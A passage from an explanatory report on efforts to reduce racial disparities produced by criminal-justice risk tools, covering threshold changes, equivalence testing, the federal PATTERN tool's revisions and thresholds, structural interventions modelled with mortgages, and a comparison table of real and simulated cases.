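where the gap can be in labels, error rates or some other measure, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. A model can satisfy a constraint in unhelpful ways, as when demographic parity on COMPAS data led to low-risk labels for about 98% of people.

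Changing the threshold moves the cutoff between risk labels without changing anyone's score. As in Kentucky, the effect on the racial gap depends on how many people of each race score between the old and new cutoffs.

### A 10-point fix with a 2-point result

Suppose a county's tool labels 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants high risk. In 20% of cases, the judge would detain the defendant with a high-risk label but release them with a low-risk one. In the rest, the label makes no difference. Judges detain 20% of white defendants labelled low risk and 40% of those labelled high risk. The rates for Black defendants are 30% and 50%, because judges are harsher towards them whatever the label. Engineers then adjust the tool to label only 40% of Black defendants high risk.

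| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants labelled high risk | 50% | 40% |
| White defendants labelled high risk | 30% | 30% |
| Gap in labels | 20 points | 10 points |
| Black defendants detained | 40% | 38% |
| White defendants detained | 26% | 26% |
| Gap in detention | 14 points | 12 points |

The gap in labels falls by 10 points, but the gap in detention falls by only 2 points (10 × 20%). Giving both groups the same share of high-risk labels would still leave a 10-point gap in detention.

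A 2-point change is also hard to detect. If judges detain about 30% of defendants, a study would need roughly 66,000 defendants, split evenly by race and by version of the tool, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The first-year analysis of the Wisconsin trial had 1,891.

### Why the gap in detention might not move

| Possible reason | What researchers would see |
|---|---|
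| The tool has little effect on decisions | Judges make similar decisions with and without the tool |
| The fix improved a fairness measure but changed few labels | Scores change, but few people cross the threshold |
| Officials offset the fix | Judges treat people with the same label differently after the fix |
| Human judgement produces the same gap | Judges without the tool detain different people, but with the same racial gap |
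| Opposing effects cancel out | The gap narrows in some courts or types of case and widens in others |
| The study is too small | The range of estimates includes effects large enough to matter |

In the example, judges could offset the whole fix by detaining 33.3% of Black defendants with a low-risk label instead of 30%. The overall detention rate for Black defendants would return to 40%. A researcher who looked only at that rate would conclude that labels didn't matter, although the new labels had changed how judges responded to a low-risk label.

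The evidence clearly supports the claim that a tool adds little to the racial gap when the tool has little effect on decisions, or when judges would produce the same gap without it. A tool that leaves the gap unchanged may still affect who goes to jail. The evidence is more ambiguous when judges use overrides to offset a fix. This suggests that they might also restore the gap if the county scrapped the tool, but a rule that limited overrides could make the same fix work.

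If the fix changed few labels, researchers can learn almost nothing about the tool from its failure. If the tool's effects cancel out, it adds little to disparity on average but could still be a major cause of it in some courts. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need the score, label, decision and outcome for each person, before and after the fix. They also need some cases decided without the tool.

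### How to show that an effect is small

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may be just as compatible with a large one. An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is small. Before seeing the results, researchers decide how large a change would matter, say 3 percentage points in either direction. They then test separately whether the data rule out an increase of at least that size and a decrease of at least that size. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the effect is small by that standard. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −3 and +3 percentage points.

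In Virginia, the estimated change in the racial gap in incarceration was −0.2 points. The published 95% range implies a 90% range of about −2.6 to +2.2, which is narrow enough to be evidence that any effect was small. Among men in the Wisconsin trial, the estimated change in the cash bail gap was −1.2 points, but the 90% range of about −9 to +6 is too wide to support the same conclusion. Neither change was statistically significant.

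This margin was chosen after the results were known, so it can only illustrate the method. The three-point margin may also be too generous. If "adds little" means less than a tenth of a 14-point gap, the margin is 1.4 points, and Virginia's range is too wide for that margin.

An effect can also be statistically significant but small. If a very large study estimated that a tool added 1 point to the gap, with a 90% range from 0.5 to 1.5, it would show that the tool caused some of the disparity, but less than 3 points of it.

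### A successful fix doesn't identify the cause

Changing a tool can narrow a disparity that the tool did not create. Suppose judges in another county produce a 14-point racial gap with or without a risk score. Engineers redesign the score, and the gap falls to 10 points. The old score accounts for 4 of the 14 points, or 29%, when compared with the redesigned score, but for none of them when compared with judges working alone.

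The county should probably adopt the new score. But scrapping the old one would not have narrowed the gap. The redesign's success is not evidence that the old score had widened it, since a good tool can reduce a disparity that came from the police, the judges or the law.

### The federal prison tool

The US Justice Department has repeatedly revised the tool it uses in federal prisons, partly to reduce racial disparities. It created the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) under the First Step Act of 2018. According to the department's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), each prisoner gets one score for the risk of any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, and another for the risk of a violent arrest. The tool has separate versions for men and women. Each score falls into one of four levels (minimum, low, medium or high),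 and the higher of the two becomes the prisoner's overall risk level.

A prisoner's risk level affects how soon they can leave. Prisoners whose offences don't disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved classes, work or other activities, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk. They also generally need a minimum or low level to use the credits for an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release.

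The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, from the department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, reports that officials dropped two inputs before the department began using the tool. They removed age at first arrest and voluntary surrender because they believed these inputs worsened racial disparities. Accuracy hardly changed, with the area under the curve for men's general risk going from 0.80 to 0.79. But the same revision added measures of recent misconduct, counted more prison programmes and changed the thresholds, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of dropping the two inputs.

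Two of PATTERN's developers, Hamilton and Kigerl (2022), reported that it reduced racial disproportionality, but reviewers found coding errors in the data used to develop it. Correcting the errors changed 37 of the 60 possible weights. In a test on the November 2020 prison population, the corrected weights moved about 4% of prisoners between the two lower and the two higher risk levels. The new version, PATTERN 1.3, fixed the errors but left the racial differences in prediction about the same.

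### Moving the thresholds

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the thresholds for general risk, partly to reduce racial disparities. Women who scored 35 to 38, for example, went from medium to low risk. The department projected the effect using data on people released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017.

| Men at minimum or low general risk | Old thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
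| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

The gap between white and Black men shrank from 24.0 points to 22.1, and the gap among women shrank from 5.1 to 4.3. The department also reported that the ratio of white to Black men in the lower levels fell from 1.76 to 1.42, but the percentages in its table give 1.51.

The disparity grew when measured as a ratio. Black men were 1.54 times as likely as white men to be rated medium or high risk under the old thresholds (68.3% and 44.3%), and 1.64 times as likely under the new ones (56.9% and 34.8%). The change still clearly benefited the roughly 11 in every 100 Black men who moved to a lower level. It helped a similar proportion of white men, so the percentage-point gap barely narrowed.

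The violent-risk tool limits the benefit further. The department kept that tool's thresholds unchanged as a public safety check, so a man whose general risk fell to low is still ineligible for early transfer if his violent risk is medium or high. Among men released in the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, the violent tool alone put 1.1% in the higher levels. Among 2019 releases scored with the new general-risk thresholds, it put 4.5% there, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The groups differ, but the increase suggests that the violent tool cancels part of the change. The published figures on how the two tools overlap are broken down by sex but not race, so they don't show how this affects the racial gap.

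### Scores that mean different things

Moving a threshold can't correct a score that means different things for different groups. Among men released in the 2019 fiscal year, Black men were about 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men with the same general score to be arrested again or return to federal custody, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. But Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offense.

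These errors explain why reweighting the inputs is difficult. Using 2014 and 2015 releases, the reviewers calculated that making other men's general scores comparable with white men's would require subtracting 1.4 points for Black men, 3.4 for Hispanic men and 13.5 for Asian men, and adding 15.2 for Native American men. They tried to achieve something similar by repeatedly finding the input that contributed most to the racial differences and adjusting its points. This helped some groups but could not work for all, because the tool overestimated the risk of some and underestimated the risk of others. Adding or subtracting points by race would be simpler, but American courts might find it unconstitutional.

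The errors also change over time. The overestimate for Black men was not statistically significant in the 2014 and 2015 data, but it was about 2 points for 2016 releases, 3 for 2017 and 6.6 for 2019. A correction based on the earliest data would soon have been too small. The published 2019 results imply that Black men's scores would have needed to fall by roughly 6 or 7 points, not 1.4. Even that reduction would have closed only about half of the 13-point gap between Black and white men's average scores.

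Correcting both tools could also lower Black men's general scores and raise their violent scores. Because the higher of the two risk levels counts, some men would gain nothing from a lower general score, and others would be worse off with a higher violent score.

PATTERN's reviewers have since experimented with a fairness constraint. *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque, 2025) reports that the constraint made scores match actual rearrest rates more closely within each group, but with some loss of accuracy. At its strongest, the constraint would assign every prisoner the same average risk, so the tool would no longer distinguish between them.

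The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that officials can't settle whether PATTERN is fair until they deal with errors in the tool, its inputs and its definition of reoffending. One option is to measure reoffending by convictions instead of arrests. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) records that critics and experts urged the Justice Department to consider this in 2022. The Bureau of Prisons began work with the University of California, Berkeley, on collecting conviction data in 2023. Using convictions could remove the effect of arrests that didn't lead to conviction, but convictions still depend on whom the police arrest.

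### Did anyone leave prison sooner?

The published reviews don't show whether the new thresholds changed who left prison, or when. The review published in 2024 still covered only people released before prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020. It used the scores those people would have received, so it can test the tool's predictions but not the effect of a label on release. By 5 April 2022, the department had moved more than 6,100 prisoners to supervised release, halfway houses or home confinement under the credit system, but the new thresholds weren't due to take effect until a month later.

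A better label may not always have led to an earlier move. Only 57% of the men released in 2019 had offences that made them eligible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits* (2026) found that the prison bureau had not applied all the credit earned towards halfway houses and home confinement for 21,190 of the 29,934 people reviewed, or 71%. GAO's *Federal Prisons* reports that the bureau also completed only about 75% of initial risk assessments on time.

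If release dates did not change, these delays would be an obvious explanation, and the result would be weak evidence about PATTERN's influence in a system that applied credits properly. A useful test would compare how early transfers changed after May 2022 for women who scored 35 to 38 and for women who scored slightly higher, because only the first group's general risk level changed.

### Changing what a prediction does

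All three fixes try to change who gets a high-risk label, but a county can also change how much the label affects detention. In the earlier example, labels contributed 4 points to the detention gap, because the 20-point gap in labels was multiplied by the label's 20-point effect on detention. Halving that effect would reduce the detention gap from 14 points to 12, as halving the gap in labels did. It would also lower detention rates more, from 40% to 35% for Black defendants and from 26% to 23% for white defendants.

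Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, calls such changes structural interventions. For risk scores, they might include shorter jail or prison stays and more social services, so that a mistaken prediction does less harm.

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, built a mathematical model of the idea using mortgages. A lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold. Paying on time makes a borrower more likely to repay in future, and paying late makes the borrower less likely to. If *p* is the chance of repaying, *k* the gain from paying on time and *c* the size of the late penalty relative to that gain, the expected change for an approved borrower is

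*kp* − *ck*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a typical member of an advantaged group has a 90% chance of repaying and a typical member of a disadvantaged group has a 70% chance. Paying on time adds 5 percentage points and paying late takes away 10.

| Policy | Change, advantaged | Change, disadvantaged | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to both | +3.5 | +0.5 | 23 points |
| Threshold of 80%, so lend only to the first | +3.5 | 0 | 23.5 points |
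| Lend to neither | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| Lend to both, with a late penalty of 2.5 points | +4.25 | +2.75 | 21.5 points |
| Lend to both, with no late penalty for the disadvantaged group | +3.5 | +3.5 | 20 points |

No threshold narrows the original 20-point gap, and only a threshold that refuses everyone stops it from growing. Zhang and Hosoi prove a more general version, under certain conditions, for groups whose members have different chances of repaying. Lower penalties slow the gap's growth and leave both groups better off. To narrow the gap, the lender or the government would have to do more, such as helping the disadvantaged group with payments.

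In earlier work, Cruz Cortés and colleagues (2022) modelled a fairness constraint and two changes outside the algorithm, one to the groups' starting scores and one that gave the disadvantaged group a boost. According to Zhang and Hosoi, the two outside changes were more effective in many situations. The comparison depends partly on the size of each change, which the modellers choose, so Zhang and Hosoi vary it. They find that the best choice depends on how hard structural change is to achieve and how much a policymaker values equality relative to efficiency. Even a policymaker who cares more about efficiency may sometimes do best by helping only the disadvantaged group.

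The mortgage result doesn't carry over directly to courts, because a refused applicant in the model is no worse off than before, whereas a detained defendant may lose a job or a home. Raising the threshold for detention could therefore help disadvantaged defendants in a way that no lending threshold can in the model. The evidence that changing consequences works in criminal justice comes from reforms such as Kansas's decision to end supervision for some people.

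### The cases compared

The table includes simulations as well as real changes.

| Case | What changed | Comparison condition | Racial result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland simulation | PredPol chose where to patrol | None | Black residents targeted at about twice the white rate | Whether analysts would have chosen the same places |
| Baltimore simulation | PredPol chose where to patrol | Heat maps of past crime | Smaller gap in police share than with a year-long heat map in at least six of eight settings | Whether police records reflect actual crime |
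| Chicago's first list | Police listed 426 people | Similar unlisted people | Not estimated | The list's share of any disparity |
| Los Angeles trial | PredPol chose patrol boxes | Analysts' boxes | No detectable difference in arrests | The effect of targeted patrols, or of slow feedback |
| Jabri's unnamed jurisdiction | Officers stopped receiving certain boxes | Similar boxes that officers never saw | With patrols, a higher ratio of Black to white arrests for serious crime, but little change in the numerical gap | The effect on stops that officers did not record |
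| Kentucky bail | The law added a recommendation | The same score without a recommendation | Lenient bail rose 8 points less for Black defendants | The effect of the score itself, or on time in jail |
| Virginia sentencing | Courts introduced a score | Other felonies, before and after | No detectable change in the incarceration gap | Whether the score moderately widened the gap in sentence length |
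| Travis County bail | The county introduced a score | Bookings just before the change | Not estimated | Whether the brief rise in releases helped both races equally |
| Wisconsin trial | Judges saw the PSA | Cases without the PSA | No detectable change among men | Whether there was a moderate effect in either direction |
| Utah trial | Judges saw the PSA | Cases without the PSA | Not reported in the main analysis | Who benefited from the rise in releases |
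| Broward sentencing | The county adopted COMPAS | Similar people sentenced earlier | The gap in confinement widened | Whether other changes in the courts contributed |
| New York simulation | An algorithm replaced judges | Judges' actual decisions | The gap in release rose from 7.2 to 10.4 points | How judges would use the algorithm's advice |
| Kansas supervision | The state ended supervision for some people | People the law did not cover | A 17-point gap in returns to custody disappeared | The effect of any risk tool |
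| PATTERN thresholds | Officials raised the general-risk thresholds | The same scores with the old thresholds | The projected gap between white and Black men at lower risk fell from 24.0 to 22.1 points | Whether anyone left prison sooner |
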